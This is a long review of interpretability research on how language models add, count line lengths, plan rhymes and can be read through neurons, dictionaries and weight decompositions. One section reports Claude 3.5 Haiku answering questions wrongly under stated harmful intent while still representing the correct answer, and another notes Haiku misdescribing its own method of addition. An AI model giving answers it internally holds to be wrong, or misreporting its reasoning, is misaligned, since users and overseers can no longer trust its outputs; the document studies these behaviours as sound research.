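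Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", rather than a general algorithm or a memorized list of sums. They argue that the waves Zhou and colleagues found are only part of the mechanism.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". The graph has two main paths, one for the answer's last digit and one for its rough size:

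1. Latents at each number represent its last digit and its approximate size.
2. On the last-digit path, a latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates latents for "the sum ends in 5".
3. On the rough path, a latent for "about 36 plus about 60" activates one for "the sum is near 92".
4. The two paths together favour 95. The other numbers ending in 5, such as 85 and 105, are further from 92.

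The rough path only needs to narrow the answer to a range of ten numbers, such as 88 to 97, because only one number in that range ends in 5.

The latents in step 2 work like entries in an addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs something like them. A latent adds up a contribution from each number and fires if the total is above a threshold. A latent that detects a sum of 5 must fire for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so its totals for those two pairs together exceed twice the threshold. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so the latent must also fire for at least one of these pairs, neither of which sums to 5. It therefore can't detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers, and an intermediate step has to recognize particular combinations first.

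Interventions mostly confirmed the graph. When the researchers suppressed the latents for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. Suppressing the rough-size latents left the last-digit path almost unchanged.

The latent for 6 + 9 also fires in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku has to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this latent with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The same rule works in tables, citations and sums, so it is more general than the word "heuristic" might suggest.

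The graph contains no step for carrying the 1, although Haiku described that method when asked how it got the answer.

### Do these accounts conflict?

In all four accounts, the model computes the answer's rough size separately from its last digit or similar properties, and combines the two at the end. Zhou and colleagues found this split in long and short waves, Kantamneni and Tegmark in large and small circles, Nikankin and colleagues in rules about ranges and remainders, and Lindsey and colleagues in two paths of latents. The last two findings are not fully independent, because Lindsey and colleagues borrowed Nikankin and colleagues' way of plotting a unit's activity. But the models, the units and most of the experiments were different, so the split is probably the best-supported claim about how language models add.

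The disagreement over whether the models use an algorithm or heuristics is mostly about whether to describe single neurons or the whole activation. Both teams studied neurons in GPT-J. A neuron that fires when the sum is even fits both the rule "the result is even" and a wave that repeats every two numbers. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity of important neurons with combinations of waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real activity. People who describe neurons one at a time will find many rules in a model whose whole activation fits one helix.

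Some differences go beyond the choice of units. Haiku has latents for answers that begin with 9 or 95, which waves with the four chosen periods do not describe well. This supports Nikankin and colleagues' view that waves are only part of the mechanism. But Ameisen and colleagues suspect that some of their less important and less readable latents are by-products of a wave-like representation that their dictionary split up.

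It is also unclear whether later layers read the answer from one shared representation of the sum or whether each rule adds its support separately. GPT-J's activations at the last token fit a helix for *a* + *b*, but many of the rules concern only the result, so their combined output would also depend mainly on *a* + *b* and might fit a helix too. To settle this, researchers would have to isolate the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not.

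The accounts also differ on which parts of the model compute the sum. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2-XL, attention was mainly responsible for short waves, and so for the last digit. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly moved the numbers to the last token, and the MLPs calculated the answer. These claims differ about the models, not the units, but both could be true because GPT-2-XL is a different network and had extra training on addition.

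### Judging a dictionary by a known circuit

Researchers know what certain activations should contain for the indirect-object task, which is rare for a real language model. In the prompt about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues' circuit depends on three facts: the repeated name (John), the other name (Mary), and which of them came first. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used these facts to build dictionaries by hand for GPT-2 small, then evaluated SAEs against them.

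Their supervised dictionaries describe each activation in the circuit as

activation ≈ overall average + vector for the repeated name + vector for the other name + vector for the order

The vector for "Mary is the other name" is the average activation over all prompts where this is true, minus the overall average. If these averages were (3, 0) and (1, 1), the vector would be (2, −1). To change Mary to Anna, the researchers subtracted Mary's vector and added Anna's.

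They compared the result with that of a more drastic intervention, replacing the whole activation with the real one from a prompt about Anna. The model gave the same answer under both interventions in more than 80% of cases for each fact and each part of the circuit they tried. For the repeated name this is weak evidence, because the model often gave the same answer without any edit. The dictionaries' success is also evidence for the circuit, since the edits should have failed if the circuit depended on different facts.

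Makelov and colleagues then trained SAEs on the same activations, some using only prompts for this task and others using ordinary web text. In the editing test, an algorithm chose whichever latents would bring each prompt's activation closest to the target. The latents did not have to match names, so an SAE that divided up the information in an unexpected way could still do well.

| Dictionary | Latents changed per edit | Result |
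|---|---|---|
| Supervised | One removed, one added | Agreed with the full replacement in over 80% of cases |
| SAE trained on the task | 2 to 6 | Could change the order, but changed the other name only to a small extent |
| SAE trained on web text | Often 32 or more | Had a clear effect only after replacing much of the reconstruction |

As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on the task with their directions fixed at random values. These SAEs did much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the task, so the editing test can detect a bad dictionary. But they did about as well as the SAEs trained on web text, the kind researchers normally use.

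The results for labelling looked better than those for editing. Many latents in the web-text SAEs matched one of the three facts or a combination of them, and the kinds of latents found at each attention head fitted the role that Wang and colleagues had given it. A dictionary can therefore help to identify what information is present even if it is not much use for changing that information.

Two faults in the SAEs may explain some of the poor results. One name mover head uses both the repeated name and the other name, and removing either has about the same effect on the output. Yet the SAEs found many latents for the other name and few for the repeated one, whose vectors were slightly shorter. The researchers call this problem occlusion, and when they weakened the vectors for the other name, latents for the repeated name began to appear. The SAEs also split the order of the names, which has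 only two possible values, into ten or more latents with no clear meaning.

Toy models reproduced both faults. In one model, the activations formed two random clusters, so the obvious dictionary has two latents. An SAE with enough randomly placed latents achieved a lower training loss than this dictionary, even with unlimited data. This suggests that more data would not necessarily prevent the splitting, because splitting can lower the training loss.

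Direct tests like this are rare because they need a real network in which another method has already established what information the activations carry. Here that knowledge came from the circuit, and toy models helped explain why the SAEs missed some of the information.

The answers are still uncertain. People chose the three facts, and a different description might fit the network just as well. Makelov and colleagues studied one task in one small model, and say that they did not tune their SAEs exhaustively. The SAEs also used the L1 penalty, which many later designs have dropped. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how dictionaries can fail than of how good current ones are.

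### Counting characters along a curve

Much of the text that language models learn from has lines of a fixed maximum width. Predicting where a line ends depends on how many characters the line already contains, how wide lines are in the document, and how long the next word is. The model's input is a sequence of tokens, which doesn't directly give any of these lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines end.

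In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", but a space and eight letters would bring the line to 51 characters, so Haiku starts a new line. If the element is tin, the line would reach only 46 characters, so Haiku continues it.

An attribution graph showed in outline how the model predicts a line break. Latents for the current character count and the width of the previous line activate latents for the number of characters left on the line. These combine with latents for the planned word to predict the break.

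The researchers then looked for more latents that track the character count, and found ten. Each fires over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges overlap, so two or three are usually active at once. The obvious interpretation is that Haiku represents ten features, such as "early in the line" and "a little further along".

The dictionary's ten latents divide one quantity into overlapping pieces, but the model's representation of it can be described more simply as a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the 150 averages lie along a single twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The ten latents point to places along this curve, and mixtures of neighbouring latents approximate the stretches in between.

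To check that Haiku uses the curve, the researchers removed the six dimensions. This worsened Haiku's predictions of line breaks much more than its other predictions. They also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, which changed whether Haiku broke the line.

A straight line would be a poor way to store the count, because keeping 150 positions far enough apart would require enormous activations for high counts. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a similar problem with addition. A line fitted GPT-J's number vectors very well, but adding numbers along it got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would avoid such large activations but need 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions is a compromise, and its twists keep the positions distinguishable.

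The curve also makes it easy to compare two quantities. Suppose, as a simplification, that counts and line widths both lie on a circle, with count *i* at the angle *iθ* and width *k* at *kθ*. If an attention head rotates the counts forward by *eθ*, the match between a count and a width is

cos((*k* − *i* − *e*)*θ*)

This is largest when exactly *e* characters are left. For example, with *e* = 8, a count of 42 matches a width of 50, and the same rotation works for every width. The formula closely resembles the one the toy networks use to score answers in modular addition, but here the network subtracts instead of adding.

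Haiku has attention heads that do this with the real, more complicated curves. Before the rotation, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one of these heads rotates them, the similarity rises to almost 1 for the best-matching pairs. Several heads use different offsets, because a single head would give similar outputs for, say, 5 and 17 characters left.

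Gurnee and colleagues also used their understanding of the heads to make Haiku miscount. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length disrupted Haiku's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

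### What a list of directions leaves out

Together, the ten latents reconstruct the curve well, and an explanation that uses only latents can describe the whole computation. But that explanation needs many connections between count latents and width latents to describe a single geometric rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra complication a "complexity tax".

The number of latents is also a poor measure of how many things the model represents. Dictionaries of different sizes contained similar count latents, but some of these latents split further according to the line width. There are no separate features to count, so no dictionary size would give the correct number.

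Overlap between directions also means something different here. In the toy model of superposition, the experimenters generated features independently, so overlap only caused interference, in exchange for fitting more features into the same space. On the curve, the directions for 42 and 43 characters overlap because the counts are close, which is useful information. The directions for counts further apart have negative similarity, and at still greater distances the similarity becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this rippling pattern with a toy model of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, in which each point attracts its neighbours and repels all the others. The ripples appeared simply because many ordered points had to fit into few dimensions.

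Gurnee and colleagues still relied on the dictionary's latents to show them where to look, although the roles of many latents became clear only after tests on text with known line widths. They had first tried to understand the behaviour with probes and patching, and made little progress. They did not know then that the model keeps line width separate from character count, or that it represents width mainly at line breaks. A linear probe for the count, fitted after an early layer, explained 98.5% of the variation, which could have misled them into thinking that the count lies on a straight line.

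The researchers could describe the geometry because they could label every token with its character count. They used only latents for the parts that involve meaning, such as the choice of "aluminum", because nobody knows which quantities to measure there. Those parts may also contain curves, which a dictionary would present as lists of loosely related latents.

The table sets out what each method contributed to the three cases and what remains open:

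| Computation | Feature dictionaries | Circuit tracing | Toy models | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Latents for last digits, rough sizes and entries in an addition table | Two parallel paths in Haiku, with interventions on each | The idea of looking for circles and waves | How a model turns representations of two numbers into one of their sum |
| Indirect objects | Latents with sensible labels that gave poor control | The three facts used to judge the dictionaries | Reproductions of occlusion and excessive splitting | Whether newer, better-tuned SAEs would match the supervised dictionaries |
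| Line length | Ten latents that led researchers to the curve | The order of the steps and the heads that compare count with width | An explanation of the curve's ripples | How Haiku works out the line width from several earlier lines |

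## Can a network be read without a feature dictionary?

In the work on addition and line length, researchers got some of their best results by studying single neurons or the shape of whole activations instead of dictionary features. Dictionaries had seemed necessary because the toy model of superposition suggested that large networks store many more features than they have dimensions. The residual stream and the MLP neurons may differ in whether they do this.

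### Where a large model might use superposition

There is good reason to expect superposition in the residual stream. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens but only 768 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular, and later layers have to fit grammar, topics and facts into the same space. This doesn't quite prove superposition, because if a model described every token by a few hundred independent properties, all the overlap between tokens would reflect real similarities, as it does between nearby character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

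The connections between features may be in superposition too. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out that this could happen even with a perfect list of features, because features in different layers communicate through the narrow residual stream. Anthropic's researchers had suggested that the connections in Haiku between latents that are never active together were accidental, but Turner and colleagues say there was no further evidence for this at the time. Turner and colleagues have since trained a one-layer transformer small enough that they could score each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps.

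The evidence for neurons is weaker. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and others trained probes on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, limiting each probe to a few neurons. In early layers, no single neuron detected phrases such as "social security" well, but a few polysemantic neurons together did, as superposition predicts. In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to one feature.

Polysemantic neurons alone are not enough evidence of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other possible causes, including features with perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. For example, a network with two neurons could store one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both features, but the features would not overlap. *Computation in superposition* also says there are few worked examples of networks that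 calculate with superposed features. It studies a toy network that recognizes valid pairs of first names and surnames.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, which would probably not be worth correcting. Her claim is about models near full capacity, since a model with room to spare doesn't need superposition anywhere.

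### The car and the dogs

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues presented one circuit as an example of superposition. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, and in the next layer the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They interpreted this as a way of saving neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so the network could store the car signal in the dog neurons and recover it later.

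Cammarata, who helped find the circuit, now says that no later neuron reads that combination. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese account of his essay, describes how he re-examined the circuit by tracing gradients and ablating connections. He concluded that the "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical. A car seen from the front fits this description, so the car signal belongs in these neurons, which then help recognize both cars and dogs.

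He blames the mistake partly on feature visualization, a technique that adjusts an image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. The training data contained far more dogs than cars, so the adjustments tended to produce pictures of dogs.

Cammarata similarly reinterprets the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts as a detector of V shapes. Leiphone reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame and V-shaped sprays of water from fireboats, while round shapes push its activation in the negative direction. These other images are better evidence for the description than the resemblance between cats and cars, because people can find something in common between almost any two things.

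Cammarata also retrained the network with newer design features, which other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original network, which had the same size and training data. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for different kinds, but he did not find neurons that combined unrelated things.

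In the most extreme test, he reduced an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. This layer has no residual stream to carry information around it. All ten neurons were still readable, and one responded to curves and rings that had previously been split among ten separate detectors.

This is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. In the toy model, superposition helps only when features are rare. When features are common, the network performs better by ignoring some of them or merging them in a single direction, much as the broad curve neuron does. Curves are common in photographs, so both theories may predict this result. A better test would narrow a layer that has to handle thousands of rare features, as layers in language models do.

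Other researchers got different results when they studied the original InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) split some of its polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. According to Leiphone, Cammarata found that SAE features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. Both findings could be right, because a feature can respond to a wide range of images that all have something in common.

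### One main job

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles in language models have one main function. Another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, though in a different model and with older tools.

He warns that these percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation has to be before the researchers ignore it. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it counts as responding to several related things unless the threshold is high enough to exclude those weak responses. Cammarata doesn't consider the score very important and included it because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

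He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to respond to new things related to those it already responds to. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This explanation could be too flexible, since a patient researcher can connect most pairs of concepts in three steps. Watching neurons during training, as Cammarata has done, is a fairer test, because the intermediate steps should appear in the right order if the explanation is correct.

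### From descriptions to predictions

In the companion study, Tigges and colleagues test neurons more systematically. They use a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token.

First, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall by about 6%. Most of the experts' effect on the model's predictions therefore comes from the strong activations, so Cammarata's decision to concentrate on them is reasonable.

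Next, the researchers asked how many functions each neuron has. For each neuron, they traced which earlier parts of the model made it fire and which later parts used its output, rather than comparing the texts that activate it. They then grouped the cases with similar circuits. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare second use, for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

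Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- *Detection.* A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- *Simulation.* The judge predicted the neuron's activation at each token, in text where it fires strongly. Using these predictions in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
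- *Writing new inputs.* Text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is limited evidence that the descriptions are precise. Random text seldom mentions Colorado, so even the description "places in America" would score well for a Colorado neuron. A harder test would use passages about Utah. The simulation result is stronger evidence, because an overly broad description would predict activity at the wrong tokens and make the model's predictions worse.

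Tigges and colleagues obtained the first result while leaving untouched the shared expert in each layer, which processes every token. inneratom-ai calculated that, with the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together would reduce this to 12% for the same increase in loss.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert neuron processes only the tokens that the router sends it. If those are all similar, its strongest activations will fall on similar tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has done this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the router's choice depends less on the token.

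Shone and Dunlap found some support for the neuron approach in Llama 3.1 8B, a model without experts. They report that what a neuron adds to the residual stream keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

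### Circuits made of neurons

If neurons are readable, researchers may be able to trace circuits without training a dictionary first. Arora, Wu and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to an output (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ICML 2026). On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. They conclude that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE latents.

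They also repeated the task of naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons carried out particular steps, such as going from a city to its state, and steering these sets changed the answer. These neurons are parts of the network itself, so the intermediate step that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku is not specific to transcoders.

In Li and Subramani's preliminary comparison, the latent circuits were much smaller than the neuron circuits, so the claim about sparsity may depend on the task and on how researchers choose the parts of a circuit.

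### What the critics dispute

Cammarata's essay drew objections before the companion study appeared. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes several that MIT Technology Review reported. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture, and objected that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

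The November study answers the first half of Potts's objection because it has a stated procedure, numbers that others can check, and tests that neurons could have failed. It does not directly confirm the 90% estimate, which came from another model and a different kind of audit, and inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test that estimate.

Requiring a description to predict and simulate a neuron's activations is a much stricter standard than requiring it to seem plausible. But the simulation result covers only strong activations, so it only partly answers Nanda's complaint about the word "readable". Whether this changes the overall picture depends on how much of the difficulty of reading a network came from unreadable neurons.

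Hilton is right to object that describing each neuron, like defining each word in a book, does not explain how the neurons work together. inneratom-ai found that the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons per token, and the largest about 286,000, to stay within the 2.9% increase in loss. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read an explanation with 286,000 parts for a single token. Cammarata accepts that his findings are not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

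### Splitting the weights

Neurons and latents both describe activations. Parameter decomposition instead splits up the weights, where a network's mechanisms are. In January 2025 Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and others introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which writes all of a network's weights, *θ*, as a sum of components:

*θ* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₃ + …

Any list of numbers can be split in endless ways, so APD also requires that the network use as few components as possible for each input and that each component be as simple as possible. During training, APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter for an input, runs the network with only those, and penalizes any change in the output.

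Suppose a toy network stores three features in two dimensions. Its weight matrix has three columns, one for each feature. The correct decomposition has three components, each with one of the columns and zeros elsewhere, because the network then needs only the first component to process an input that contains only the first feature. APD found the correct components in a toy model of this kind with five features in two dimensions. It also worked on toy networks that spread a calculation over two layers.

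APD needs a lot of memory because every component is as large as the whole network. A thousand components for a model with a billion weights would require storing a trillion numbers. APD was also sensitive to its settings, such as the number of components it could use for each input.

Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey reduced both problems later in 2025 with stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). It splits each weight matrix into much smaller pieces, each of which reads one direction, *v*, and writes one direction, *u*:

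*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

A matrix with 1,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 4 million entries, but one of these pieces takes only 5,000 numbers. Small extra networks estimate how important each piece is for the current input, from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance, *g*, and 1:

multiplier = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*, where *r* is random between 0 and 1

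A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can be randomly set to any strength. Training lowers the importances as far as it can without changing the network's output. Setting strengths randomly guards against treating two pieces as unnecessary just because they cancel out. Removing both would have no effect, but if the first stays at 0.9 and the second falls to 0.2, they no longer cancel and the output changes.

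SPD recovered the known mechanisms of toy models more accurately than APD, and it worked on slightly larger and more complicated networks. Its pieces resemble the latents of a transcoder, which also read one direction and write another, but the pieces have to add up to the network's real weights, whereas a transcoder only has to approximate the layer's outputs. This should make SPD less likely to produce a shortcut like the memorizing latent in Olah's toy model. Researchers still have to label the pieces and work out which of them belong to the same mechanism.

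VPD, a successor from Goodfire, works on the weights of language models. Linsefors cites it as evidence against superposition, because fewer MLP pieces were in use than there were neurons. If the neurons performed many more calculations than there are neurons, one would expect more pieces. The count is not decisive, however, because a typical MLP input matrix has four times as many neurons as stream dimensions and, by a basic result in linear algebra, can be rebuilt exactly from no more pieces than it has stream dimensions. VPD may also miss rare mechanisms, as SAEs miss rare features.

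### Training a network to be readable

*A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* describes two responses to superposition. Researchers can extract features from existing networks or design networks that are less likely to develop superposition. Leo Gao and others at OpenAI took the second approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

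Such a network has few weights available for superposition. Storing a feature across twenty neurons requires weights to write it to all twenty and more weights to read it back, so the network performs better if the feature has its own neuron.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping the loss below a fixed target, replacing each removed part with its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well.

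One task was to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit uses two neurons in the first layer. One fires on any quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. A researcher can follow the whole calculation through individual weights, without a dictionary, a replacement model or error nodes.

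In another task, the model must decide whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the earlier tokens. The researchers realized that a long list would dilute this average, so they used long lists to make the model close too few brackets. As with the extra mention of "Mary" in the indirect-object task, they predicted this mistake from the circuit.

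The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Sparser weights give simpler circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the largest commercial models have many thousands of times as many.

Sparse training also produces a new model rather than explaining one that people already use. Gao and colleagues therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with maps that translate activations between the two at each layer. In early tests, they changed a concept in the sparse model, translated the change to the ordinary model, and shifted its output in the expected direction. But the sparse model is then a substitute, like a transcoder, so researchers would have to check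 whether it reaches its answers in the same way as the original.

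## Can these methods explain a large model's decision?

The computations traced in most detail so far end in a single token with an obvious right answer, such as a sum or a state capital. People usually want explanations of other model behavior, such as refusing a request or deleting a file without being asked.

A good explanation of a decision identifies its internal causes, lets researchers predict what the model will do if they change those causes, and rules out other explanations of the same behaviour. Ruling out other explanations matters because very different causes can produce the same text. For example, a model that gives a wrong answer to a dangerous question may be withholding the right answer or may have failed to find it.

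Circuit tracing comes closest to this standard on short factual prompts. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) extended the Dallas experiment to all 50 US states. An automatic procedure sorted the latents in each graph of Gemma 2 2B into labelled groups, which the researchers used to try to replace each state's capital with every other state's. This worked for 72.8% of the 2,450 pairs. Random latents matched in number and layer worked for 0.7%, and latents chosen only for their influence in the graph worked for 4.2%, so the labels are informative. But a pair counted as a success if any combination of the city, state and capital groups worked at any of several strengths, so the labels did not predict exactly which change was needed. The success rate was lower for questions about the founders of companies (42%) and the first names of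 painters (19%).

### Wrong answers under pressure

In November 2025 Purvi Goel and others at Anthropic published a preliminary study of a behaviour they call harm pressure. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

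The harmful context usually did not change which answer Haiku represented as true. Haiku has latents that fire on the correct option in a multiple-choice question, and in 93% of cases these latents were still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one.

The interference must happen in the attention itself, before the late layers. The attention heads that normally copy the correct letter forward often attended more to the wrong option. If Haiku had selected the right option as usual and a late layer had then flipped the answer, these heads would still have attended mostly to the correct one.

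These heads normally match a latent at the end of the prompt, which signals that an answer is needed, with "correct answer" latents, and this raises the attention score of the right option. When the user states a harmful intent, another latent becomes active at the end of the prompt. The researchers call it "refuse and redirect" because, on ordinary text, it fires when an assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It combines with latents for harmful phrases to lower the right option's attention score.

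Some made-up numbers show how this can reverse the answer. Suppose the normal matching gives the correct option a score of 4 and the wrong one a score of 1. The refusal latent has an activation of 2, and the harm latent has an activation of 2 on the correct option and 0.25 on the wrong one. If the weight between the two latents is −1, the pair adds −4 to the correct option's score and −0.5 to the wrong one's. The table compares this simplified model with what happened in Haiku:

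| Condition | Score of correct option | Score of wrong option | Haiku's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful intent | 4 | 1 | 100% |
| Harmful intent stated | 0 | 0.5 | 48.1% |
| Refusal latent suppressed | 4 | 1 | 93% |
| Harm latent strengthened on the wrong option | 0 | −3 | 81% |
| Harm latent suppressed on the correct option | 4 | 0.5 | Not consistently restored |

The first four rows agree with the experiment, but the last does not. If harm latents on the correct option lower its score, suppressing them should restore the right answer, but it did not do so reliably. Goel and colleagues suggest that Haiku may spread its assessment of harm over many latents and layers. They also found that the parts of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct interact with the refusal latent in ways they could not characterize.

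Other evidence supports this account. The interaction between the refusal latent and the harm latents was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of latents, while the refusal latent barely interacted with the "correct answer" latents. Suppressing the refusal latent only where some middle-layer heads form their queries worked as well as suppressing it everywhere, so the latent must act largely through attention.

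This mechanism does not require Haiku to work out how to mislead the user. Accuracy close to 50% also fits muddled attention better than a policy of choosing the wrong answer, which would bring accuracy close to zero. The study does not explain where the mechanism came from. Before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant, the base model answered every question correctly even when the user stated a harmful intent. Later training must therefore have created the mechanism or extended an existing one to these questions.

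### Planning a rhyme

Unlike a one-token multiple-choice answer, a line of verse has many tokens, and its early words may depend on its last one. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The same "rabbit" latents appeared in a graph for the word "like", so the planned word seemed to shape the words before it. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

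When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents at the line break, Haiku ended the next line with "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they activated latents for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. For example, after a line about rain, Haiku wrote "And all the world is wet and green." In the carrot poem, steering had an effect only at the line break, so it is unlikely that these latents promote a word wherever they are active. However, the researchers found latents for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

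*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if the same internal representation causes it to write a particular word later and to write earlier words that lead up to that word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas". This is not planning, because the model would write "is" even without representing "Austin".

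Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an". Only the largest model did this reliably, and the smallest two always wrote "a". In the graphs, latents for "accountant" activated others that promote "an". Removing these planning latents made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five corrected many mistakes. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all the other latents fixed, so the "accountant" latents act at least partly through other latents.

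The same models did much less planning in rhyming couplets. Hanna and Ameisen steered the models by changing the latents for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes without steering. Although the models represented the coming rhyme, the words they wrote before it did not make it more likely. With the last word removed and the steering still on, they produced the new rhyme as often from the original second line as from the one written under steering. In a small minority of couplets, the largest models had latents for a specific word, which may help them plan short phrases such as "in the night".

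*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more positive results using a similar definition. It finds evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and describes circuits that resemble Haiku's. The two papers' results may differ partly because they measure preparation differently. Both require more evidence than a probe that can predict the rhyme, and *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also separates places where a probe can predict the rhyme from places where replacing the activation changes the rhyme. The experiments on Haiku are good evidence that a model can plan a line, but they do not show how often models do so.

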